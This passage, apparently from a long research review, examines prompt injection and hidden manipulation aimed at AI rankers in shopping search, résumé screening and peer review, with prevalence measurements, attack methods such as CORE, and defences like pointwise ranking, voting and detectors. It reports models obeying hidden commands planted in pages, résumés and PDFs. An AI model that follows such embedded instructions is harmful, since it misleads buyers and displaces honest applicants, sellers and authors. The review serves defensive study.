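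Because the model assumes identical products, it also leaves out the harm to buyers when an injection promotes a worse product, so all the damage in the model comes through β. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 kinds of attack on 600 recommendation cases and found that sellers could get flawed products recommended up to 83 percentage points more often. Buyers are harmed most when the sellers of such products win, and these sellers also have the least to lose from an exchange of attacks.

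### Restraint without a threat, and rivalry that never settles

A seller that loses sales to an injection can counterattack, complain to the platform, improve its product or do nothing. The model includes only counterattack, and it assumes that fear of counterattack keeps sellers from attacking.

The sellers in Tang and colleagues' study had little reason to fear retaliation. Each seller began every round in a new session with no memory of earlier rounds, so it could see the current descriptions and the previous round's sales but couldn't remember who had started exaggerating. Its instructions did not mention rivals or honesty. If only the threat of retaliation restrained sellers, these should all have exaggerated as much as was profitable. Instead, in 16 of the 20 markets they mostly added features that their own evidence supported, although inflated claims could have won them more sales.

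The difference came from the model that wrote the descriptions. Adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims made the Gemini sellers mild, while telling them that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen made them worse. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed mild under both instructions. As more sellers hand their listings to AI agents, restraint may depend as much on what those agents are willing to write as on δ. That restraint would be fragile, because the seller writes the instructions and can choose the agent.

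Competitors may also react to one another without any long-term plan. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers that want an AI search system to cite them. Each makes any edit that raises its current payoff, which is its share of the citations minus a penalty for moving away from its original text. If the system gives all the credit to the document closest to its answer, some of these games have no stable outcome, because at every point at least one publisher can gain by editing again. When credit varied smoothly with closeness, simulated publishers usually reached a stable outcome. The model covers edits of every kind, not only injections, but it suggests that competitors might keep rewriting without reaching either lasting peace or a steady state of mutual attack, a possibility that Hu's model leaves out.

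### A platform that responds

The platform makes no decisions in Hu's model, but Hu derives its options from the four numbers. Detecting hostile content, auditing rankings at random and separating retrieved text from instructions all lower *p*. Rate limits and stricter review after repeated suspicious edits raise *c*. Demoting pages that take part in simultaneous attacks reduces what attackers earn from those attacks, which works like a lower β. Reputation systems, long-term contracts and permanent audit records make future honest business more valuable, which works like a higher δ.

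Raising *c* is the safest of these in the model, because a higher cost always lowers the required δ, and with two sellers attacks become unprofitable once *c* exceeds *p*/2. Lowering *p* can backfire, so Hu recommends combining it with the others. Hu also suggests deterring sellers by designing search engines so that mutual attacks severely degrade the recommendations. That would harm shoppers and honest sellers as well as attackers. Demotion has a similar effect on attackers' profits without making the recommendations worse for everyone else.

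The analysis so far assumes that the platform can set *p* and keep it there. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) instead models a platform and suppliers that adapt to each other. In each round, the suppliers see the current defence and rewrite their documents to get around it. The platform sees only the documents before and after rewriting, and has to infer what the suppliers are doing. In a five-round simulation on shopping queries, a standard warning in the model's prompt soon lost most of its effect, and the rewritten documents accumulated unsupported claims.

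Xu and colleagues also give a reason why a platform might defend itself less. If manipulative wording tends to appear on good pages, penalising it pushes useful pages down too. The stronger this correlation, the weaker the platform's optimal penalty, and past a certain point the platform does best not to penalise manipulation at all. The researchers propose rewarding checkable facts as well as punishing suspicious edits. Their model treats the suppliers as a single player, so it has no retaliation between rivals, but it suggests that *p* would gradually rise again after each new defence as sellers learned to avoid it.

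## How common hidden manipulation is among job applicants, sellers and authors

In the best available measurement, about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden manipulative text. Job applicants seem to have a strong incentive to attack, and if incentives alone determined their behavior, nearly all of them would hide something. Adding a hidden line of text takes almost no effort, and applicants for the same job rarely know who their rivals are, so they can't retaliate as the two sellers in Hu's model can.

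### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched two collections of résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ for hidden manipulation. The first holds 83,277 résumés that passed through a candidate-matching system between July 2024 and November 2025. The second holds 113,405 from employers' applicant-tracking systems, going back to July 2019. The researchers' detector flagged 993 résumés in the first (1.19 percent) and 1,037 in the second (0.91 percent), or 2,030 in all.

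The detector first uses simple rules to find text that a human reader would miss, such as type smaller than 4 points or letters that nearly match the background. About 2 percent of résumés contain such text. GPT-5 then reads only the suspicious excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. The researchers built a second detector that uses a vision model to compare the page images with the extracted text and identify any text not visible on the page. It costs 134 times as much per résumé, so they used it only to check the first.

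Most of the hidden text was planted data, mainly lists of skills, which made up 90.5 percent of the cases in the first collection and 95.7 percent in the second. The remaining cases, about 140 résumés or one in 1,400, contained a command. None of the hidden text looked like the work of an optimizer. Duke University's own account, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), nevertheless describes the hidden text as instructions.

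In the older collection, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching system also fell, from about 1.5 to about 1.0 percent, although the number of manipulated résumés kept growing because more people applied. The paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits the rise in 2024 but not the later fall.

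Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, presumably to fool software that searched for keywords. Much of the 1 percent may therefore reflect a practice that predates such screening. The rise of about half a percentage point in 2024 could be a response to language models, but in the older collection it had disappeared by the end of 2025.

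### How firm the 1 percent is

Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés from the matching system. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Scaling up the confirmed cases gives an estimate of about 724 manipulated résumés, or 1.17 percent. The main detector flagged slightly more, 1.28 percent, and about 86 percent of its flags were correct.

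The last row is the weakest evidence because, even though no manipulation was found in 100 résumés, both detectors could still have missed it in up to 3 percent of that group, at the 95 percent confidence level. The true rate of hidden manipulation in this pool is therefore probably between 1 and 4 percent.

The count also covers only hidden text, so it leaves out applicants whose visible text includes invented experience or a sentence of self-promotion like those Baxi and colleagues tested.

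We also don't know whether any of the 2,030 applicants gained. The résumé data didn't include hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test attacks on live systems because that could have harmed real applicants.

### Much higher figures from surveys and recruiters

According to *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey report from the hiring software company Greenhouse, 41 percent of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters. This is hard to reconcile with finding hidden text in only 1 percent of résumés. If 41 percent of applicants used the trick and everyone sent the same number of applications, users would have included it in only about one in 40 of their applications. Someone who has made such a file would surely send it more often than that. Some respondents may have thought the question covered ordinary tailoring of keywords.

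In the same survey, 22 percent of hiring managers said they had caught hidden injections in résumés. The rate among applicants could still be low, since a manager who receives a few hundred résumés would probably get at least one with a hidden injection.

ManpowerGroup, the largest US staffing firm, reports hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10 percent of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The firm's head of AI told The Independent that the share across all its résumés is probably in single digits. A broader definition of hidden text can't fully explain the gap between the 10 percent figure and hireEZ's, because even the first step of the hireEZ detector, which applies regardless of intent, flagged only about 2 percent. ManpowerGroup may have a looser detector or a different mix of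 applicants. It hasn't published a method or error rate, so its figure is much weaker evidence than hireEZ's.

### Sellers who hide instructions for AI assistants

Khodayari et al. (2026) report the largest count of injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 typical phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, and other sources brought the total to 15,387.

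About a tenth of these injections, 1,521 on 139 sites, tried to improve someone's reputation. They included 1,040 that promoted content or products, 502 that demanded positive reviews, and 48 that promoted a job candidate, with some overlap. Far more came from site owners who wanted to keep their content out of AI systems, detect bots or make a scraper produce nonsense. Counting injections can exaggerate how many people are involved. Of the 542 that demanded to be cited as a source, 541 used the same wording on a single site.

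At most about one page in a million carried a reputation injection. This rate can't be compared directly with the résumé rate, because most web pages aren't competing for a recommendation. The search also looked for explicit commands, mostly in English. A similar search of the résumés would have missed more than 90 percent of the cases, so planted claims on seller pages could be many times more common than these commands. *GEOHunter* describes a network of nearly half a million promotional placements, which suggests that sellers invest far more in visible persuasion than in hidden manipulation.

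Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar scan, which also found businesses trying to make AI assistants promote them over others. Most attempts were simple, but one complex text seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. The post reports a 32 percent rise over three months only in its malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, so the figure isn't evidence that sellers are attacking more.

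The clearest evidence about vendors concerns AI recommendation poisoning, in which a link carries a prompt that plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts in links from email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, across more than a dozen industries. Free tools now generate these links, and their makers advertise them as a growth hack. Microsoft doesn't say how many links or companies it examined, so its findings show that ordinary firms do this, but not how common it is.

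The commands on web pages may have little effect. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, which they supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate reached 8 percent for small models that read the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage is invisible to human visitors. Only some of these injections promoted anything, and summarising one page is a different task from choosing between competitors, so rankers may respond differently.

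### Authors who hide prompts in papers

The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4 percent. If a conference keeps its acceptance rate roughly steady, a paper that gets in through manipulation takes the place of another.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv in July 2025 that contained hidden text addressed to AI reviewers. Ten only demanded a positive review, three asked for acceptance, and two did both. The other three dictated an outline for the review that described the paper's strengths as outstanding and its weaknesses as trivial. Seven of the 18 used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

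The eighteen known cases can't be converted into a rate. Lin searched publicly posted papers for known phrases, so the search would miss any author who hid a prompt in the conference submission and deleted it before posting the paper. Conferences could measure the rate from the submitted files they hold, but ICLR reported no figure in its review of its 2026 process.

A hidden prompt works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, and some reviewers do so even after promising not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of another conference, ICML, hid instructions in every submitted PDF. The instructions told any model that read the file to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use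 AI. The true number must be higher, since a reviewer could avoid detection by rewording the output. In the organisers' tests, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time.

Models will obey a harmless hidden request, but changing their verdict on a paper may be harder. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested prompts that real authors had used and found no clear benefit, because the model already rated the paper very highly without them. In Lin's tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. More elaborate text can work, however. Lin cites an experiment in which manipulation raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

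Some authors defended their prompts as traps for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this defence for the 18 papers because all the prompts favoured the author, whereas a real trap could ask for something useless, such as a review of a different paper. ICML's organisers made the same distinction in a 2025 statement (quoted in Willison, 2025). They called prompts that seek a favourable review misconduct, even when the reviewer is also breaking the rules.

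### Why so few applicants do it

Missed cases can't be the main explanation for the low rate among applicants, because even the upper limit for hidden manipulation is only about 4 percent of the résumés in the audited pool.

Ignorance of the trick doesn't explain the rates well either. People who work in technology should be among the first to hear of it, but their rates were 1.26 and 1.04 percent in the two collections, barely above the averages of 1.19 and 0.91. The rate also fell during 2025, when The Star reported from interviews with recruiters and candidates that the trick was spreading. Both findings could be right if hidden commands became more common while hidden keywords declined, but Zhang and colleagues don't report separate trends. Ignorance may matter more among authors. Lin's searches found no cases on preprint sites for psychology, biology, medicine or the social sciences,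 where fewer researchers work with language models.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that fear of exposure caused the recent decline, as more employers learned to look for hidden text. But losing one application is a weak deterrent for someone unlikely to get the job. Suppose an applicant has a 5 percent chance of an interview and believes hidden text would double it if nobody noticed. If the only penalty is rejection, hiding the text improves the applicant's overall chance of an interview as long as the risk of being caught is below 50 percent. Fear would deter such a person only if detection seemed likely or the consequences extended beyond that job, such as a recruiter keeping a record.

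The same decline could occur if applicants doubted that the trick works. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so someone who tried hidden text a few times without success might well give up. Others may have switched to AI tools that put the same keywords into the visible text, where they wouldn't count as hidden. Doubt could also explain why applicants prefer planting skills to planting commands, since screening software often sorts a résumé into fields and may discard a stray instruction. That preference fits equally well with applicants repeating a trick they learned before language models.

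Honesty is the hardest explanation to test. In the Greenhouse survey, 52 percent of those who had not used hidden text said they were considering it, which suggests that many have no firm objection. But the survey's figure for actual use looks far too high, so the 52 percent figure deserves little weight.

The résumé data therefore count against missed cases and ignorance as the main reasons, but they can't separate fear of being caught, doubt that hidden text works, and honesty. An employer could test for fear and doubt by telling one random group of applicants that it checks for hidden text, telling another that hidden text has no effect on its ranking, and telling a third nothing. A lower rate of hidden text in the first group than in the third would point to fear, and a lower rate in the second than in the third would point to doubt.

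### What a low rate means for honest entrants

Even if few résumés are manipulated, many honest applicants will compete against one, because applicant pools are large. If 1 percent of résumés are manipulated, independently of one another, a pool of 100 has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one manipulated résumé. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Share of résumés manipulated | At least one in a pool of 10 | At least one in a pool of 100 |
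|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (commands only) | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 4% (upper limit in the audited pool) | 34% | 98% |
| 10% (ManpowerGroup's figure) | 65% | almost 100% |

If 1 percent of résumés are manipulated, someone who applies for ten jobs with 100 applicants each will almost certainly compete against at least one manipulated résumé.

The assumption of independence may be wrong. If all the manipulated résumés went to a fifth of employers, 5 percent of the applicants there would be manipulating, and nearly every pool at those employers would contain at least one manipulated résumé. The other employers would receive none, so only about 20 percent of pools would be affected, with an average of five manipulated résumés each.

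Applicants exposed to manipulation may also each lose very little. Suppose an employer interviews five of 100 equally qualified applicants, so each has a 5 percent chance, and one uses hidden text to raise that chance to 50 percent. The other 99 now share 4.5 interviews on average instead of 4.95, and each one's chance falls to about 4.5 percent. No single applicant would notice the difference, although together they lose almost half an interview.

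Attacks also work better when they are rare. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on résumé screening, cites experiments in which injected self-promotion improved an applicant's rank when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but stopped working once it became widespread. If 1 percent of applicants use hidden text, an applicant who uses it in a group of ten will be the only one doing so 91 percent of the time.

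## Ranking methods that limit one entry's influence

Pointwise ranking, which judges each entry alone, prevents interference but not displacement. An injection in camera D's entry leaves the scores and relative order of A, B and C unchanged, so each falls by at most one place. If several sellers attack, an honest entry falls by at most one place for each attacker that passes it.

Judging each entry separately prevents more harm when places aren't limited. In the test by Nestaas and colleagues, Bing recommended both similar cameras until an attack promoted one of them. If Bing had judged each camera separately, the attack couldn't have reduced the rival's recommendations. Similarly, if an employer interviews everyone who scores above a fixed mark, an injection can't hurt honest applicants. If the employer interviews only the top three, an injection can still displace one of them.

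Entries also have to stay isolated from one another until the final answer. If a second model reads the top few entries together to write the recommendation, interference can return there, even if the ranking step scored every entry alone.

### Ties at the top of the scale

Pointwise rankers often give whole-number scores, such as 1 to 5, so many entries tie. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting rules equally well. The models tied 85 to 93 percent of the pairs when they scored each answer alone, but only 2 to 7 percent when they compared the two answers directly.

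A maximum mark limits what an attacker can gain. Suppose A and B have the maximum of 5, C has 4 and D has 2, and an injection raises D to 5. If the system breaks ties at random, A and B each fall by half a place on average, and C falls by a full place. Attackers can manipulate some other ways of breaking ties. If the system uses the retriever's score, a seller can raise it by repeating the shopper's likely query. If the system asks a model to compare the tied entries, one entry's text can again affect how the model judges the others.

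However, the maximum may be easy to reach. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for four-word phrases that raise the mark of any text they are added to. On a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which resisted ordinary injections in the comparisons described earlier, the phrases raised the average mark from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.9 to 4.6 for chat replies, enough to put nearly any text first. When they searched for phrases that win pairwise comparisons, the average chance of winning rose only from 50 percent to between 51 and 57 percent. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to attack because the phrase has to work against any rival text. Scoring each entry in isolation may therefore make first place easier to take, even though it limits what each rival loses.

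### A full round of comparisons

In a full round of pairwise comparisons, the model reads X's injection only in the comparisons that include X. With 100 entries, that is 99 comparisons out of 4,950. The injection can still change how the honest entries rank against each other. Suppose that, without an attack, A beats B and X, B beats C, C beats A and X, and X beats B. If X then adds an injection and wins all its comparisons, A and C each drop from two wins to one, which ties them with B.

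| Entry | Wins before | Average place before | Wins after | Average place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |

The places are averages because the system breaks ties at random. The model judged A, B and C against one another as before. A and C lost only their wins over X, but those wins were their whole lead over B. Each falls by 1.5 places on average, which is further than a single attacker could push them under pointwise ranking. B gains half a place on average from X's attack.

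The damage is limited because each honest entry loses at most one win to X. A lead of two wins survives, but a lead of one can become a tie, and a tie can become a deficit. The result also depends on circular preferences. Once X wins every comparison, the honest entries are ranked by their comparisons with each other, as if X had never entered. Here those comparisons form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so they give no order. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 10.8 percent of samples with Llama-3-8B and 7.6 percent with Llama-3-70B. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also notes that circular preferences are frequent in language models.

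If the system runs only some of the comparisons, ranking by number of wins penalises the entries that happen to meet X. The Bradley–Terry model, which *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) uses to rank conference papers, can avoid this. It gives each entry *i* a strength θᵢ, so that *i* beats *j* with probability exp(θᵢ)/(exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)), and picks the strengths that best fit the results. If X never loses, its best-fitting strength has no upper limit, and a defeat by X has no effect on the loser's estimated strength. But if X loses even once, its strength can be finite, and defeats by X then count against honest entries.

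### Sorting shortcuts and shared prompts

Sorting algorithms save comparisons by assuming that the results are consistent. If they are, a complete sort puts X first and leaves the honest entries in order. If the results are circular, the final order depends on which comparisons the algorithm runs, and X's wins can change which ones it runs.

Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, picks one entry, puts the entries that beat it above and the rest below, and repeats this within each group. Suppose it picks X first in the example. Without the attack, A and C go above X and B goes below. C then beats A, so the order is C, A, X, B. With the attack, all three go below X. If the algorithm next picks B, A goes above B and C goes below, so the order is X, A, B, C. C drops from first to last because the algorithm never compared it with A.

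A knockout tournament can do similar damage even when preferences are consistent. If the best camera loses to X in the first round, it is eliminated, but the second-best camera can still reach the final. A system that recommends both finalists would then omit the best camera, which would have come second if every pair had been compared.

Listwise prompts let one entry influence the ranking even more, because the model reads that entry's injection during every judgment, including those between two honest entries. The injection could, for example, disparage a named rival. Even ordinary text in one entry has some effect on how the model orders the others. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7 to 11 percent of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and 14 to 17 percent when it came first.

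That difference fits decoder-only models, where only earlier text can influence how the model reads an entry. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) tested this mechanism in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. If a model could connect the honest documents with a planted false one while reading, it was less likely to produce the correct answer from its internal representation of the honest ones.

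They then blocked those connections, so that the model processed each document separately and combined them only when it wrote the answer. With one planted document among five, the share of questions to which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the attacker's answer fell from 41 to 17 percent in one dataset and from 68 to 41 percent in a harder one. Correct answers rose by much less, from 33 to 37 percent and from 15 to 23 percent. Blocking the connections prevented about 40 to 60 percent of the successful attacks, but the model often gave another wrong answer instead.

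### Comparison amplifies distractions but uses more information

Two studies suggest that comparing entries makes a model easier to distract. In one, Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two answers each model preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. The preference reversed in about 35 percent of cases when models compared the two answers directly, and in about 9 percent when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

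Some of that gap could arise because coarse marks rarely change. But in a test where one answer broke the formatting rules and sounded assertive, separate marking still identified the better answer reliably. The accuracy of direct comparison fell sharply, especially when the answer broke only one or two of the three rules.

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), used 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice, in percent.

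| Model | Misleading pairs, scored apart | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored apart | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

Comparing entries was less accurate than scoring them separately on misleading pairs but more accurate on ordinary ones, perhaps partly because separate whole-number scores often tie. With GPT-4o, comparing lowered accuracy by 2 points on misleading pairs and raised it by 17 on ordinary ones. On these figures, an operator that cares only about average accuracy would do better to compare unless more than about 90 percent of pairs are misleading. For GPT-3.5, the break-even point is about 36 percent. If only one résumé in a hundred contains hidden manipulation, comparing is clearly better by this standard. However,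 average accuracy doesn't show who is harmed by the errors, and errors caused by misleading entries harm their honest rivals.

Neither study tested commands or hidden text, so their results apply more to persuasion than to instruction injection. They also seem to conflict with Raina and colleagues, who found separate marks much easier to manipulate than comparisons. But the attacks differ. An optimised phrase exploits a weakness in how one model assigns marks, while an assertive tone makes a text look better beside a plainer one. A ranker's weak point may therefore depend on which attack sellers use.

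Jeong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model first assesses each answer alone and then compares the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68 to 78 percent but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67 to 64 percent. An injection could still influence the final comparison.

Scoring every entry against a fixed reference is another compromise. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models that scored answers separately identified the better one in 65 percent of adversarial pairs on average, and in 72 percent when they had a reference answer. A camera ranking has no correct answer to use as a reference, but an operator could write a description of a typical camera and have the model score every entry against it. Competitors could not tamper with that description.

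Operators that can modify a model can also score entries independently in a single call. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) put all the entries in one prompt but prevent the model from connecting one entry's text with another's, and give every entry the same position relative to the user's history. Each score then depends only on that history and the entry itself. The model still learns from comparisons, because training rewards it for ranking the better entry of each pair higher. On film recommendations, nDCG@10 was 0.82 with a small Llama model, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary listwise ranker trained on the same data. On books, it was 0.39 compared with 0.41.

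Zhang and colleagues tested the same design against their attack on input order. On films, it cut the share of promoted items from 12 percent to zero. Its ranking quality was 0.78, slightly above ordinary pointwise scoring (0.76) but below the listwise ranker (0.83). Training an ordinary listwise ranker to give similar scores under different input orders cut the share to 0.7 percent on films and from 48 to 6.7 percent on books. Because that training targets the effects of order, an injection might still affect its rivals' scores.

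### Votes over sources and votes over judges

Some defences for question answering process sources separately and put the results to a vote. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved passages into groups, have the model answer from each group, and combine the answers. Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question once from each of ten passages, each answer counts as one vote, and one passage is malicious. If the nine honest passages produce a vote of six to three, the attacker can only make it six to four. The winner is safe whenever its lead among the honest votes exceeds the number of malicious passages, whatever those passages contain.

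For free-text answers, the method counts each keyword at most once per answer and has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords. On a dataset of questions about current events, accuracy was 71 percent without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack for 38 percent of questions. In their tests, the success rates of actual attacks fell from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

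*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second model to detect contradictions between the separate answers. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it favours documents that the search engine ranked higher. When the last of ten documents contained an injection, GPT-4o-mini answered 65 percent of questions in one dataset correctly with this defence and 41 percent without it.

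These methods work because honest sources tend to agree on facts, but competitors have no such reason to agree. If ten shops' pages each recommend the shop's own camera, every camera gets one vote and none has a lead to protect it. The method of Shen and colleagues would presumably detect that every page contradicts the others and keep only the page the search engine ranked first. That would remove nine sellers, most of them honest, to stop one attacker. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes most documents don't contradict one another, and that it favours the view of the highest-ranked documents when several valid views exist.

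Voting over independent reviews makes more sense, because each reviewer can assess all the cameras. But a seller that controls several review sites gets several votes, and the main proof by Shen and colleagues assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious.

A ranker can also take votes from several models instead of several sources. This suits competing entries better, because the models have no product to sell. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an attack can't change the verdict of an odd-sized committee if a majority of its models agree and the attack changes none of their verdicts. Suppose five models judge a pair and an injection fools each one independently with probability 30 percent. The injection then fools a majority 16 percent of the time. If it fools each model 60 percent of the time, it fools a majority 68 percent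 of the time, so the committee does worse than a single model.

It is also doubtful that the models in a committee would fail independently, since Xing and colleagues found that text written against one small open model worked about as well on three others. Using models from different developers might help, although choosing them is difficult. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 10 models as judges with 15 attacks and 8 defences, and found no model family that was consistently robust.

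Another option is to rank entries in many small random groups. With 100 entries in groups of ten, X is present in only about 8 percent of the groups that contain both A and B (8 of the other 98 entries fill the remaining places). If A ranks above B in a clear majority of their shared groups, X can't reverse that majority by interfering in the few it enters. X can still win those groups, so it can still displace other entries, and the many extra calls cost money.

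### Training models to ignore commands in entries

Developers can also train a model to treat entries as data. They put commands into the data portion of training examples and reward the answer the model should have given without them. A ranker trained this way should still read a sentence such as "rank this camera first", but should not follow it. This training makes the model follow such commands less often, but it offers no guarantee like those of the voting methods.

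Models vary widely in how well they resist commands. *OI-Bench* (2026) adds an injected option to questions about which software tool to use, and words it in four ways, including one that promises a bonus and one that makes a threat. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the injected option in 2 to 3.5 percent of cases, depending on the wording, and Qwen3-8B in 6 to 21 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose it in about 3 percent of cases under social pressure but 21 percent under a threat. These models differ in many ways besides this kind of training, so the gaps between them don't measure its effect.

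Haiku's low rates also don't extend to plain ranking claims. In tests by Caville and colleagues, such claims moved a page from the bottom of the list to the top on the same model.

Isolation protects other entries' scores regardless of what kind of text the attacker uses. If D's page falsely states that camera A overheats, a model trained to ignore commands may still rank A lower when it reads both pages together. A pointwise ranker never reads D's page while it scores A, so the claim can't affect A's score. But if D's page falsely states that D has the longest battery life of any camera, neither defence prevents D from rising.

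## Detecting and demoting manipulated entries, and the honest entries caught by mistake

A platform can also look for manipulated entries and move them to the bottom of the ranking. If it identifies them correctly, the honest entries get their places back. But if it flags an honest entry by mistake, the owner can lose far more exposure than they would have lost to an attack. Suppose camera A ranks first of ten. An injection that pushes A into second place cuts its exposure from 1 to 0.63, as in the earlier example. If the platform mistakes A's listing for an attack, A drops to tenth and its exposure falls to 0.29.

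### How SCI-Defense flags an entry

Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense, their detector for persuasive text, measuring both the attacks it stopped and the harm it did to honest entries. A language model judge scores each entry from 0 to 1 on each of the five persuasion devices described earlier. The judge's instructions include a harmless and a manipulative use of each device. For example, one plain safety certification should score low on authority, while many endorsements should score high. The judge does not assess whether the claims are true.

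The system then combines the five scores:

*S* = the larger of the weighted average and 0.5 + 0.6(*m* − 0.65)

Here *m* is the highest of the five scores, and the second term counts only if *m* is at least 0.65. The system flags an entry when *S* reaches 0.55. Because the judge scores in steps of 0.1, a single device must score at least 0.8 to trigger a flag on its own. The engine hose listing scored 0.9 for guided narrative, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for the rest. Its weighted average was only 0.34, but its highest score raised *S* to 0.65. With the weighted average alone, the judge would have caught only 4 to 5 percent of the attacks in the main test.

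Two simpler gates cover attacks that don't rely on argument. One uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to find strings of tokens so improbable that they are probably gibberish. The other checks for inflated relevance, such as an unusual density of search terms and listed uses, or superlatives that the product's star rating contradicts. Any of the three gates can flag an entry.

The ranker orders all the entries, and the system then moves the flagged ones to the bottom. This reverses displacement but not interference. If D's text led the ranker to put B above A, B stays above A after D is demoted. Yu and colleagues note that removing flagged entries before ranking would block the same attacks. Removing them first would also prevent this interference.

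### The test against CORE attacks

The attacks came from CORE, an automatic method described in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). One language model writes an argument for ranking a product first. CORE adds the argument to the product's listing and submits the product list to the ranker. A second model compares the resulting ranking with the order the seller wants and revises the argument, and the process repeats. A reasoning attack presents the argument as a step-by-step analysis, while a review attack presents it as the experience of a buyer who compared several products.

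In the CORE paper's own tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, the best version of CORE moved the last product in the list to first place about 80 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues generated one attack of each kind for each of 480 Amazon searches and 96 web searches, or 1,152 attacks in all. The attacker's entry was again last in the list, which usually had ten entries.

| | Reasoning attacks | Review attacks |
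|---|---|---|
| In top three without attack | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| In top three with attack | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| In top three with attack and defence | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| Attacks detected | 89.6% | 96.2% |
| Successful attacks blocked | 160 of 177 | 289 of 290 |

SCI-Defense blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an entry into the top three. It wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 5,754 honest texts. With the defence running, attackers reached the top three less often than if they had left their entries alone, because the system also demotes attackers that would have ranked well anyway.

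Three of the four people who wrote the SCI-Defense paper also worked on CORE, and TopCited.ai, a company the paper lists as an affiliation, already uses the detector, so an independent test would be valuable. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the attacks, ranked the entries and judged them, which may have made the attacks unusually easy for the judge to recognise. But sharing a model doesn't always help a judge. In *GEO-Bench*, a Qwen2.5-14B judge flagged 60 percent of the texts that a search method produced with a Llama model but only 22 percent of those it produced with Qwen2.5-14B, although both sets gained about the same number of places.

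### What honest entries lose

A platform could instead paraphrase every entry before ranking or cut every description to 500 characters. Yu and colleagues compared these options on 120 Amazon searches.

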